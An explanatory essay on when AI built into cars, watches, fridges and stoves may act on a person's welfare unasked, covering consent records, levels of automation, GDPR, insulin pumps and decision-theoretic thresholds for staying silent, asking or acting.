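# How AI built into cars, appliances and wearables should act on a person's welfare without a conversation

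## Devices that act on people without talking to them

An ambient agent is an AI system, built into a device such as a car, watch, fridge, stove or thermostat, that monitors sensor data and decides when to act without being asked. Some of its actions are housekeeping. Others are welfare interventions, which are actions it takes, unasked at that moment, to protect or improve a person's safety, health or wellbeing. People disagree about when a device may intervene, given that it usually can't discuss the matter with the person first. Three products show the range of these interventions.

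Tesla's drowsiness warning uses a cabin camera that faces the driver. Software looks for yawns and rapid blinks and combines them with how the driver is handling the car. If the pattern looks like drowsiness, the car sounds an alert and shows a notice on the touchscreen. Morris (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the feature had arrived and that owners can switch it off. According to CarExpert, an Australian motoring site, it works only above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving, and while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, is off.

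When an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows a screen from which the wearer can call for help or tap "I'm OK". If the wearer is moving, the watch waits for a response. Apple says that if the wearer has been still for about a minute, the watch starts a 30-second countdown with an alert that grows louder. It then phones the emergency services, plays them a recorded message and gives them the wearer's coordinates.

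Samsung (2026) describes software for its Family Hub fridge, built with Google's Gemini, that identifies the food on the shelves, predicts from past use what is running low, and sends an alert to restock. A feature called FoodNote adds a weekly report on the household's "food intake patterns", according to a company announcement, AAP's *Samsung Presents 'Your Companion to AI Living' at The First Look*. These features are not medical, but a record of what people eat is most of what a maker would need to start nudging them to eat differently. The fridge already shows sleep summaries on the same screen to family members whose voices it recognises.

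### From sensing to acting

All three products run a version of the same loop. Sensors pick up a signal, such as blinks, a jolt or a picture of a shelf. Software infers what is happening, and a further step determines whether the device acts. What happens next becomes new input.

*Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026) names four stages (sensing, understanding, decision making and action) and treats the step from prediction to action as the hard part. For Lee, a phone that predicts where its owner will be tomorrow isn't proactive until something determines whether the prediction calls for a response. The ambition is old, and Lee traces it to the computer scientist David Tennenhouse, who called for systems that "anticipate our needs and take action on our behalf". The sensors are now widespread, and Lee cites an estimate that makers shipped 611.5 million wearable devices in 2025.

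A wearable with many sensors can still miss things. Filming continuously drains its small battery, so it often has to limit use of its best sensor, the camera. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on augmented-reality glasses in which low-power, always-on sensors help determine how often the camera takes a picture. When they sampled video less often, the system missed more of the moments when the wearer needed help. This happened mainly when the wearer was moving through changing surroundings, which is when many accidents happen.

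What can the device do once it has an inference? Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that start helping before anyone gives an instruction, distinguish four choices:

- **Stay silent.** Nothing visible happens, and the device goes on observing.
- **Ask.** The device seeks a fact, a preference or permission.
- **Assist.** It offers information or a suggestion that the person is free to reject.
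- **Act.** It commits resources or changes something in the world, for instance by placing a call.

Tang and colleagues write an action as a triple (*m*, *z*, *ℓ*), where *m* is one of the four modes, *z* is the particular question, suggestion or deed, and *ℓ* is the channel and any explanation that comes with it. For the drowsiness alert, *m* is "assist", *z* is a warning about tiredness, and *ℓ* is a chime plus a notice on the screen. If a voice instead read out the driver's yawn count to the whole car, *m* would be the same and *z* much the same, but the alert would be far more intrusive.

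Silence is the usual choice, because most moments don't call for help. A watch that stays silent now can still raise an alarm a few seconds later with better data, and Tang and colleagues count that option as part of the value of silence. They also warn against treating ask, assist and act as a fixed scale from least to most intrusive. A question takes attention, a suggestion can steer the person who gets it, and an action may be hard to undo, so which intrudes most depends on the case.

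### What a conversation would have supplied

A chat assistant that suspected the same tiredness could ask how the person had slept and explain its suggestion. If the person replied that the blinking was hay fever, the assistant could take that into account and leave the decision about driving to them. The Tesla has a chime and an on-screen notice, but the driver has no way to tell it about the hay fever.

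Better microphones would solve only part of the problem, because much of it comes from the situations in which people use these devices. A driver who explains herself to the car pays less attention to the road. Someone who has hit their head on a kitchen floor may be unable to answer. A fridge serves several people, and the person standing in front of it may not be the one who ate the missing food. An ambient agent also has to decide whether to interrupt at all, whereas a chat assistant's user has already started the conversation.

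The watch comes closest to asking a question, though the person can answer only by tapping the screen. The design works partly because a missing answer is also informative. Someone who has not moved or touched the screen for a minute and a half after a hard fall is more likely to need an ambulance than someone who has got up and is looking for the button.

In place of conversation, these devices have partial substitutes that work before, during and after an intervention. Beforehand, people can change the settings. Apple, for example, lets wearers turn fall detection off or limit it to workouts. When the device intervenes, it can alert the person with lights, sounds and vibration, and a delay gives them a chance to object. Afterwards, the person can sometimes reverse the intervention, though often only partly. Apple tells people who have set off a call by accident to stay on the line until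 a responder answers and then explain that they don't need help. The device can also give notice of what happened. Apple's watch logs the fall in the wearer's health app, unless the wearer replies that there was no fall, and messages the wearer's emergency contacts after the call ends.

*Consent* is a person's agreement to a kind of action that will affect them. A chat assistant can get it by asking at the time. An ambient agent mostly has to rely on *standing permission*, which is consent given in advance to a stated kind of action, with limits and an end date, and which the person can withdraw. The device then needs a *permission record*, a stored list of what the person has allowed, to check before it acts. By that standard, a factory setting is weak consent. Apple turns fall detection on automatically for wearers who give their age as 55 or over, so a 70-year-old may be wearing a device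 that will phone the emergency services even though they never chose that setting.

An *override* is any means by which a person stops, reverses or switches off a device's action. Examples are the Cancel button during the countdown and the setting that disables Tesla's warning. The countdown is a *veto window*, a short delay before an action takes effect during which the person can cancel it. *Escalation* means moving to a stronger step, such as a louder alarm, a physical action or a call to another person. For example, the watch escalates from tapping the wearer's wrist to calling a stranger in under two minutes.

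### The ten levels of automation

Since the 1970s, engineers have had a vocabulary for describing how people and machines share decisions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely operated vehicles for underwater work. Fully autonomous robots were not yet possible, so it set out a scale of ways in which an operator and a computer could share a decision. Most readers now encounter the scale in the shorter wording of *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column below places parts of the three products on this scale. The scale wasn't designed for kitchen appliances, so the placements are open to argument.

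| Level | What the computer does | Where the three products fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Fridge: the list of food inside |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Fridge: recipes that suit the contents |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Car: the warning, taken as advice to rest |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Watch: the offer to call, while the wearer is moving |
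| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Watch: the countdown, when the wearer is still |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Car: the chime itself |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Fridge: updating the food list |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

The car appears twice in the table because it sounds the chime without prior approval but leaves the decision to stop driving to the driver. Sheridan and Verplank's original title limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, complain that later researchers stretched it to cover whole systems. A car can be assigned a level only for a specified step.

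The watch changes level according to what it infers about the wearer. An unconscious wearer can't use the veto window, so the call is in practice a level 7 action, where the watch phones and the wearer finds out later.

Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. These closely match the stages of the loop, and each can be automated to a different level. The fridge is heavily automated in the first two and barely at all in the last two, while the watch is heavily automated in all four when its wearer is motionless.

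Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an order. Filtering the options may give more power than choosing among them, and whether starting an action ranks above informing someone depends on the action and the information. A message telling a man's daughter that he has fallen again could matter more to him than a stove that turns itself off. Shneiderman (2020) objects to putting human control and machine control at opposite ends of one scale, and proposes separate scales for human control and automation so that designers can aim for high levels of both. Johnson and colleagues also find an implicit assumption in the levels that a human starts the activity and then monitors it. This is a worse problem for ambient agents, because a driver who is nodding off does neither, whereas the operator of an underwater arm did both.

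### Timers, scripts and judgements

Many devices start something without deciding anything. In an example from Samsung, the owner asks the company's voice assistant, Bixby, to run the fridge cooler in hot weather. Bixby asks at what outdoor temperature, and the owner answers 90°F. From then on, the fridge switches on its Power Cool mode whenever it is that hot outside. Because the conversation took place in advance, the system only has to check the temperature and apply the rule.

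Tang and colleagues put a timer in the same class. It goes off unprompted, but the user has fully specified the trigger, so the device makes no proactive decision. They define an intervention as proactive if it meets four conditions. The system must supply something the instruction left open, such as when to step in. It must have had a real alternative, such as staying silent. It must base its choice on beliefs about the user's goals, the surroundings and the consequences. And it must aim for a benefit the user would endorse or for the success of a shared task.

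Fall detection is hard to classify. Apple wrote the sequence in advance, including the thirty-second wait, and it has no step for judging whether a particular case is an exception. But the sequence starts when the watch classifies a jolt as a fall, an inference that no wearer specified. Apple warns that the watch misses some falls and can mistake high-impact activity for one. A rule that triggers at 90°F, by contrast, can hardly be wrong about the temperature unless a sensor breaks or the weather feed is bad. A device that acts on an estimate of a person's condition can work exactly as designed and still be wrong about the person. That seems reason enough to class fall detection with the ambient agents, even though its response is scripted.

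Tang and colleagues leave out one further case, in which a protocol requires the device to raise the alarm when some condition is met. Staying silent is then not an option, and the decision belongs to whoever wrote the protocol.

Newer systems rely more on judgement and less on scripts. Older assistants acted when predefined conditions were met. The glasses that Yang and colleagues built use an AI model to decide whether to offer help and what to offer, based on video, sound, motion, location and the wearer's preferences. Nobody could list its triggers in advance. One use they propose is a dietary reminder while the wearer is eating out.

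### What products on sale do by themselves

As of late 2026, consumer products sense and infer a great deal on their own but do rather little in response. Tesla's drowsiness feature, for example, only warns the driver. *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a page in Tesla's manual, says that owners are responsible for staying alert and that camera images stay in the car unless the owner turns on data sharing.

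Samsung's fridge identifies and tracks food unprompted, although it can't recognise anything in the freezer and Samsung concedes that users may have to correct the list by hand. It only suggests menus and what to restock. It comes closest to acting when it sends a recipe to an induction hob, where a person still has to set the heat and time with one touch. 황 (2026) describes this feature in *삼성전자, 김호윤 셰프와 '비스포크 AI 쿠킹쇼' 개최*, a Korean news report on a Samsung cooking demonstration.

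Smart glasses are similar. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve models released between September 2023 and June 2026. It describes their core abilities as recognition, navigation, summarization, translation and recommendation, and names proactive help as one of the unsolved problems.

Only the watch brings in an outside party without approval, and only when the wearer appears unable to give it. Opinion splits into four positions on how far makers should extend this exception to people who could answer but haven't, or who would say no. One is that a device may act on a person's welfare only if that person has given permission in advance for that kind of action. Another is that it may act whenever the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm of a mistake. A third, more protective position is that the device should step in even against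 the person's own choice if that choice puts them in serious danger. The fourth is that makers should leave welfare alone and build devices that only do their basic job, such as driving or keeping food cold.

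## Acting only on permission given in advance

Under the strictest of the four positions, a device may do only what someone has verifiably permitted, however large the expected benefit of doing more. A stove without permission to cut its own power must stay on, even if its sensors strongly suggest that the owner has gone to bed with a pan of oil on the heat. This seems callous, so the position needs a good argument.

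The best argument for requiring permission in advance is that it doesn't rely on the device's own estimate of the benefit. If a rule lets a device act whenever the benefit is large enough, the device has to estimate that benefit itself, using software from a company that may profit from more intervention. A wrong estimate then leads to errors about both the situation and the device's authority to act, with no independent check. If permission is required in advance, the owner, a repairer or a court can check the record to see whether it was given.

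Sensors are also a poor guide to what people want. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should an AI Act?* that the same living room can be "my home" to one person and someone else's to another, who will behave differently in it. Their paper, from a project with the appliance maker LG Electronics, is conceptual and their model is untested, but the example is convincing. A man sitting in the dark at 3 a.m. may be grieving or may just like the quiet, and a device couldn't tell which even with a sharper camera.

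The view still lets the agent use judgement within the limits. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper on assistants that stay with a person all day, Dias Ferreira (2026) says the agent must choose the best permitted action, even if an action outside the permission would be better. A clear instruction doesn't permit more actions unless the person issues it as a formal change to the permission. If several permitted actions would work, Dias Ferreira prefers the one that changes least and is easiest to undo. For example, a stove that may either lower the heat or cut the power should lower the heat if that is enough.

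### The permission record and the allowed actions

Tang and colleagues put the same idea into mathematics by separating what a device believes about a person from what the person has permitted. Beliefs can change with every sensor reading. The permission record, which they call a ledger, changes only when the system has verified one of three events: consent, a change of scope, or withdrawal. At any moment, the device may choose only from this set:

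Allowed(*b*, *κ*) = { *a* : *a* ∈ Permitted(*κ*) and Pr[*L*(*s*, *a*) > *H*] ≤ *ε* }

- *a* is an action the device could take.
- *b* is the device's current belief, a list of the states the world might be in with a probability for each.
- *κ* is the permission record, and Permitted(*κ*) is the set of actions it allows. Staying silent is always in that set.
- *s* is one possible state of the world, drawn according to the probabilities in *b*.
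- *L*(*s*, *a*) is the severe harm that action *a* would do if the world were in state *s*.
- *H* is the level above which that harm is unacceptable.
- *ε* is the highest probability of exceeding *H* that the designers will tolerate.

An action has to pass both tests. The device uses expected benefit only to rank the actions that pass. If it is unclear whether the device has permission, it must not change anything in the outside world, but it may still be able to ask.

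The risk test relies on the device's own estimate of the situation, so bad sensors can weaken it. A wrong estimate might let through a permitted action that is too dangerous, but it can't allow an action that nobody permitted.

Suppose the stove suggests turning down the heat and its owner taps "OK" ten evenings in a row. In Tang and colleagues' scheme, those taps are ordinary feedback. They can raise the stove's estimate that she would like the heat lowered automatically, and they may be a good reason to ask her, but they don't change the record of what she has permitted. She agreed to lower the heat under particular pans while she was standing there, which doesn't give the stove permission to do it when she isn't. Tang and colleagues also warn that a high acceptance rate can come from persuasive defaults or from picking people who are easy to please. If acceptance counted as permission,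 a maker could widen its products' authority by making the "OK" button more prominent.

### What a standing permission must specify

Tang and colleagues' record lists the objects a device may act on, the actions it may take, the purposes and the expiry. Work on software agents suggests additions. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on AI agents that operate a person's online accounts, adds the data the agent will see, the actions that need separate confirmation, and a log of what the agent did and under what authority. *Anumati* (2026) describes consent records for agents that deal with one another. A record can lapse on a set date, or when the terms or the other agent's capabilities change, and each new record links to the previous one to preserve the history. Capability changes matter for appliances too, because accepting a motion sensor doesn't mean accepting an update that lets it recognise faces.

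Here is how a record might look for a stove that is allowed to cut its own power. Both the owner, Maria, and the numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who gave permission | Maria, who owns the stove and lives alone |
| Object | The four rings of the hob, but not the oven |
| Purpose | Preventing a fire when nobody is watching a pan |
| Action | Cut power to the rings |
| Condition | Pan above 250°C and no movement in the kitchen for five minutes |
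| Warning | A 30-second alarm with a cancel button |
| Data | Pan temperature and movement, which stay on the stove for 30 days |
| Expiry | 1 December 2027, or any update that changes what the stove can detect |
| Withdrawal | A switch on the front panel, which also works during the alarm |

A pan of oil reaches 260°C, and there has been no movement in the kitchen for six minutes. The record of permissions includes cutting the power, so the action passes the permission test. The designers have set *H* at an injury that needs hospital treatment and *ε* at 1 in 10,000. The stove estimates a 1 in a million chance that cutting the power would cause such an injury, so the action also passes the risk test. The alarm sounds, nobody cancels, and the stove cuts the power.

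If Maria had been standing at the hob searing a steak at 260°C, the condition would not have been met and the stove would have had to leave the power on. It also may not phone her daughter, even if that would help, or restart the rings to finish dinner, because neither action is in the record. Suppose Maria had permitted restarts, but the stove estimated a 1 in 2,000 chance that a tea towel on a ring would cause a serious fire. That chance is above the cap, so the formula would still rule out the restart.

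### What counts as consent in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already has a detailed test for permission. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The company must be able to show that the person consented. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Consent isn't freely given if the person would suffer for refusing. It is also suspect if a company offers a service only to people who consent to data use that the service doesn't need.

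The rules for health data are stricter, and they cover information about a person's physiological state from any source, including a gadget. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, and for a consumer device the obvious exception is explicit consent. Turning on fall detection by default doesn't count as explicit consent, whatever other legal ground the watch's maker may have.

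The law, however, requires much less than the permission-only view. Consent is only one of six grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and the others include performing a contract and the company's own legitimate interests. The GDPR also governs only data, and cutting the power to a stove ring is not in itself a use of data. A stove maker could therefore have valid consent for the motion sensor but no permission to cut the power. The legal test is useful mainly for deciding whether an entry belongs in the record.

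### Nobody reads setup screens

If people approve every request without thinking, a record of their permissions is weak evidence of what they wanted. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite earlier research showing that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended either to prompt constantly or to leave the decision to an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. None of the 21 proposals fully combined low user effort, formally precise rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on an AI's judgement.

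Those were general-purpose software agents, which can do a wide range of things. A stove has perhaps three actions that need permission, so it can ask far less often, and at a better time. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discusses timing in *How do we ensure our IoT products process information lawfully?*, part of its *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2025, updated June 2026). One of its bad examples is a smartwatch whose owner has reached step 12 of a 20-step setup, facing one privacy choice after another. The ICO suggests spreading requests out, for instance by asking about location when the wearer first logs an activity. Products with little or no screen should send the request to a phone app. In the ICO's good examples, settings are off by default.

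That removes most of the tapping, but if the default is "off", someone who never opens the app gets no protection. A person with a failing memory is more likely than most to leave a pan on the heat, and probably also less likely to finish the setup.

### People change their minds

Being able to withdraw permission is enough in the ordinary case, provided that the withdrawal works. *Delegation Rights* argues that withdrawing permission should also stop any automated action already under way, such as the stove's countdown. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several agents pass work to one another, a withdrawal may not reach all of them, and other companies may already have stored the data. A stove that reports to an insurer through a home hub would have this problem.

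Advance permission is harder to act on when the person gave it so that it would override their own later refusal. Psychiatrists have thought about this longest. In an ordinary advance directive, a person states while well how they want to be treated if they become too ill to decide. In a self-binding directive, or "Ulysses contract", the patient goes further, consenting in advance to compulsory admission or treatment and instructing clinicians to overrule a refusal during a crisis. The name comes from the hero of the *Odyssey*, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, notes two differences from a standard psychiatric directive: a member of the treatment team signs too, and the patient can't revoke the document in the circumstances it was written for.

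Many patients like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed 565 written answers from people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favour, and most of them said that illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 who were against, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. The survey went to a charity's mailing list and only about 6% completed it, so the 82% is a rough guide to opinion among patients generally, but it does show that wanting to bind one's future self isn't a strange preference.

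Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, but in practice few people complete one and clinicians rarely use one as the basis for compulsory care. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023), van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert in the Netherlands. The interviewees described benefits, including earlier treatment and a greater sense of control, but also trouble deciding when to activate a directive, finding it in a crisis and keeping it up to date. Most of them had chosen to use the directives, so their complaints carry some weight. The timing of activation also raises an ethical problem. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that the contracts usually take effect while the patient is most likely still legally competent, so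 they overrule someone who has the right to refuse.

A person can by definition withdraw a standing permission, so it differs from a Ulysses contract. A Ulysses contract relies on clinicians who can assess the patient and on a legal procedure before anyone uses force, and a stove has neither. Suppose a man asks his stove to stay off after midnight because he cooks when drunk, and at 1 a.m. he tells it to turn on. The stove can remind him of his request and make him wait a minute. If he insists, then under the permission-only view his present answer takes priority, because the stove can't tell whether he is drunk or has just come off a late shift.

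### Emergencies nobody foresaw

Maria's record covers a hot pan in an empty kitchen, but not her collapsing while the stove is off. Supporters of advance permission can reply that permissions should specify the response without specifying the cause. "Ring my neighbour if I don't answer an alarm within two minutes" would cover a stroke, a gas leak and many things Maria has never thought of.

The European Union's data-protection regulation lets companies process personal data without consent when this is necessary to protect someone's vital interests, meaning those essential to life. For health data, the person must also be physically or legally incapable of consenting. So a watch maker doesn't need prior consent under this law to send an unconscious person's location to an ambulance service.

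Anyone who accepts an exception for emergencies agrees that a large enough benefit sometimes justifies acting without permission, at least when the person can't answer. That is a step towards weighing expected benefit against expected harm. A strict supporter of advance permission would instead ask every new owner, early and as a separate question, whether the device may call for help in an emergency, and would accept that it won't call for people who decline or ignore the question. Some of these people will come to harm that a call would have prevented. This is the view's most serious drawback, and a better-designed question can reduce it but not eliminate it.

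### Partners, children and guests

A device in a shared home affects people who never set it up. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent should govern effects on such bystanders, but leaves the question open. The answer depends partly on what the device does. Maria can let her stove switch itself off while a guest is cooking, just as she could turn the knob herself. But she can't consent on his behalf to the stove estimating how much he has drunk and telling his wife. An owner's permission covers the owner's property and information about the owner, while inferences about someone else's health need that person's agreement.

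The ICO suggests separate accounts for partners, and notices to every user when the use of their data changes. If one main account holder makes most of the decisions, the maker should explain to the others what each person controls. The ICO also describes a speaker that detects an unfamiliar voice and prompts the app to offer a new voice profile, with "yes" and "no" equally prominent. That works for a lodger, but with a dinner guest it is better for the device to do less, for example by sounding an alarm that everyone can hear without identifying anyone.

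Parents can decide for young children. Under the GDPR, when an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise that consent until the child is 16, though member states may set the age as low as 13, as the UK does. The ICO advises asking for consent again when a young person becomes old enough to decide, which matters for any device a family keeps for years.

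The law gives people less protection from members of their own household. The GDPR exempts a private person's purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply to a husband who reads his wife's sleep data on the kitchen screen, even though it binds the company that built the screen. A permission record that lists each person separately would help, but only if the maker stops the main account holder from filling in everyone else's entries.

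### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery already relies on standing permission, in a task where a mistake can kill. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can leave them unconscious within hours, and too little damages their organs over years. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts how the level will change, and a pump adjusts the dose without the wearer having to approve each change.

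Control-IQ, an insulin pump system from Tandem Diabetes Care, works within the kind of limits a permission record would contain. It raises or lowers the background flow of insulin based on the glucose level it predicts half an hour ahead, and stops the flow if it predicts a dangerous low. It can add a correction dose at most once an hour, and gives only 60% of the calculated dose. The user and a clinician enter the personal settings for these calculations in advance. The user can switch the automation off, and the pump returns to its programmed rate if it loses the sensor signal.

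*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to either this system or a pump and sensor without the automation. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) tested software that patients had helped develop. Among 97 children and adults, those using it spent 14 percentage points more of their time in range than the control group.

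These trials compared automation with manual control, so they don't isolate the effect of permission, but they show that a device kept within narrow limits can still provide a large benefit. Participants also had training, a clinician and a strong reason to learn the settings, which most people using a kitchen appliance don't have.

Some systems leave more decisions to the user than others. With Control-IQ, people estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and confirm the dose. The bionic pancreas is more automated. Users enter only their body weight to start, then say at mealtimes whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller. In a 13-week trial by the Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022), average blood glucose, measured by a standard long-term blood test, improved more with this device than with standard care. With both systems, people still choose what to eat and when, and the pump adjusts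 the insulin accordingly.

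## Acting when the expected benefit outweighs the cost of being wrong

A stove that follows a rule of weighing benefit against harm would cut the power under a forgotten pan of oil even if its owner had never filled in a permission record. It should act if a fire is likely enough and bad enough, but not if the pan probably holds a stew that somebody means to leave for three hours. The rule also covers emergencies that nobody foresaw, where relying on advance permission works worst.

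The method comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Horvitz applied it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) to software in which either the person or the program may start a task. His test case, LookOut, read messages in Microsoft's Outlook email program and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

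Horvitz gives a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes. The user either has the goal *G* or doesn't, and the software either takes the action *A* or doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, then:

Value of acting = *p* × *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*A*, not *G*)

Value of not acting = *p* × *u*(not *A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(not *A*, not *G*)

On a graph against *p*, these are two straight lines, and the software should act once *p* passes the point where they cross. Setting the two values equal gives that threshold:

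*t* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Here *C* is the user's loss from an unwanted action, *u*(not *A*, not *G*) − *u*(*A*, not *G*), and *B* is the user's gain from a wanted one, *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(not *A*, *G*). If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If *B* is nine times *C*, the threshold falls to 0.1, so a device could follow the rule correctly even if almost nine in ten of its actions were unwanted.

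The threshold for acting depends on the situation. It rises when someone is deep in another task, because an interruption does more harm, and falls when they are in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come. Asking first usually annoys people less than an unwanted action and helps them less than a wanted one, so there are two thresholds. The device stays silent below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one.

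### A stove with three options

Suppose a stove's software estimates a probability *p* that someone has left a ring on by mistake. The values below are invented, with an uneventful evening set at 0.

| Option | If there is no mistake | If there is a mistake | Value at probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Sound an alert | −1 | −3 | −1 − 2*p* |
| Cut the power | −4 | 0 | −4 + 4*p* |

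A needless alert is a small annoyance, but cutting the power needlessly ruins dinner. If there really is a mistake, cutting the power prevents the whole loss, while an alert prevents most of it but requires somebody to hear it and get up.

Tang and colleagues give a general formula for options like these, whose values are straight lines in *p*. If option *i* is worth *u*ᵢ when *p* is 0, and its value changes by *d*ᵢ as *p* rises to 1, then options *i* and *j* are equally good at:

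*p*ᵢⱼ = (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) / (*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ)

- **Silence and alert:** (0 + 1) / (−2 + 10) = 1/8, or 0.125.
- **Alert and power cut:** (−1 + 4) / (4 + 2) = 3/6, or 0.5.
- **Silence and power cut:** (0 + 4) / (4 + 10) = 4/14, or about 0.29.

The stove should therefore stay silent up to a probability of 0.125, sound the alert from there to 0.5, and cut the power above that. Staying silent and cutting the power are equally good at 0.29, but this doesn't affect the choice because the alert is better than both at that point.

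When everyone has gone out, nobody hears the alert, so it is no better than silence. That leaves the stove two options, and it switches from staying silent to cutting the power when the probability of a mistake reaches 0.29. Between 0.125 and 0.29, it stays silent where it would have sounded the alert, so it misses more real mistakes. Between 0.29 and 0.5, it cuts the power where it would have sounded the alert, so it ruins more dinners. The loss is greatest at 0.29, where an alert that someone could hear would have been worth −1.57 and the best remaining option is worth −2.86.

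A notification to the owner's phone would restore part of the range in which the stove should alert her rather than cut the power. If there is an even chance that she sees it in time, and an unseen one does no harm, the stove should still send it at a probability of 0.125 or higher, but should cut the power at 0.35 instead of 0.5. A maker that wants its stove to cut the power less often could therefore start by making its alerts easier to notice.

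The example holds *p* fixed, which understates the risk in an empty house. A ring burning in an empty kitchen is evidence of a mistake, so the sensor reading that rules out the alert might also raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.6. In that case the stove should cut the power immediately.

### The value of waiting

The figure of −10*p* treats silence as final. Tang and colleagues instead count the option of acting later as part of the value of silence, and compare:

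Advantage of intervening = value of the best allowed intervention − value of silence

The device intervenes only if the advantage is above zero, so a tie goes to silence.

Suppose *p* is 0.4 and nobody is home. Cutting the power now is worth −2.4, and never acting is worth −4. Waiting is better than either if two more minutes of temperature readings would show whether the pan is simmering or boiling dry, and the delay does only 1 unit of harm if it is boiling dry. The stove could then cut the power only if the pan is boiling dry, which makes waiting worth −0.4. Waiting remains the best choice until the delay would do more than 6 units of harm in that case, as it might with oil that is already smoking.

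Delay can help even when the need is clear. Horvitz collected data from several LookOut users and found that they spent more time on longer messages before they wanted the calendar, so he had the program delay its offer longer for longer messages.

Watching for longer has drawbacks too. Tang and colleagues subtract the loss of privacy from the benefit of any action, along with the harm from interruptions, questions and mistakes. They also point out that a device can record whether a person accepts its help, but when it stays silent, it usually can't detect whether help would have been welcome. A stove tuned on responses to its alerts would not account for the evenings when it should have sounded one but didn't.

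Besides an accurate estimate of *p*, the device needs to estimate what its intervention would change, which is harder than estimating whether something is wrong. Tang and colleagues cite research showing that a system can predict failures well and still lower the overall success rate, because stepping in sometimes ruins an attempt that was going fine.

### The value of asking

A question helps a device decide only if some answer would change what it does next. Leaving aside side effects such as politeness, Tang and colleagues put the value of a question at:

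Value of asking = E[*V* after the answer] − *V* before − cost of asking

*V* is the value of the device's best choice, and E means the average over the possible answers. If the stove can only stay silent or cut the power, then at *p* = 0.3 cutting the power is slightly better, with a value of −2.8. If someone at home could say truthfully and immediately whether she meant to leave the ring on, the stove could act correctly in either case, and *V* would rise to 0. Asking is therefore worth 2.8, minus the bother of answering.

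If nobody can answer, *V* stays at −2.8 and asking doesn't help. It does harm if the situation in the kitchen is too urgent to wait. Asking is also useless if the device would do the same thing whatever the reply.

This assumes that the device can detect when nobody is able to answer. If it can't, it can use the lack of a reply as evidence, as the Apple Watch does when it calls for help after a fall. LookOut instead treated an unanswered question as a sign that the user was busy, so it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Weighing the expected benefit against the harm of being wrong supports both designs, because a missed appointment does little harm, while an hour on the floor with a broken hip can be fatal.

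### Someone has to choose the numbers

All these results depend on the utilities. If the harm of a ruined dinner is set at 2 instead of 4, the stove should cut the power at a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.5, though nothing about the kitchen has changed. A maker that expects lawsuits over fires and none over dinners has a reason to choose the lower harm figure, and its customers would never see it. This is a weakness of the whole approach, because whoever sets the formula's inputs largely decides what the device will do, even though the formula looks neutral.

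Horvitz let LookOut's users set the utilities or just the two thresholds. Few people could put a number on how bad a kitchen fire would be, but they could choose between a stove that cuts the power at the first sign of trouble and one that does so only when trouble is nearly certain. The maker could then derive a threshold from that choice.

Tang and colleagues limit this danger by applying a separate permission test. A device that only weighed benefits against the harm of being wrong would have no such test, so it would have to rely on its estimates being right.

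### Why an unsure machine does better with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that, under certain conditions, a device that weighs costs and benefits should let a person stop it, even when its own estimate favours going ahead.

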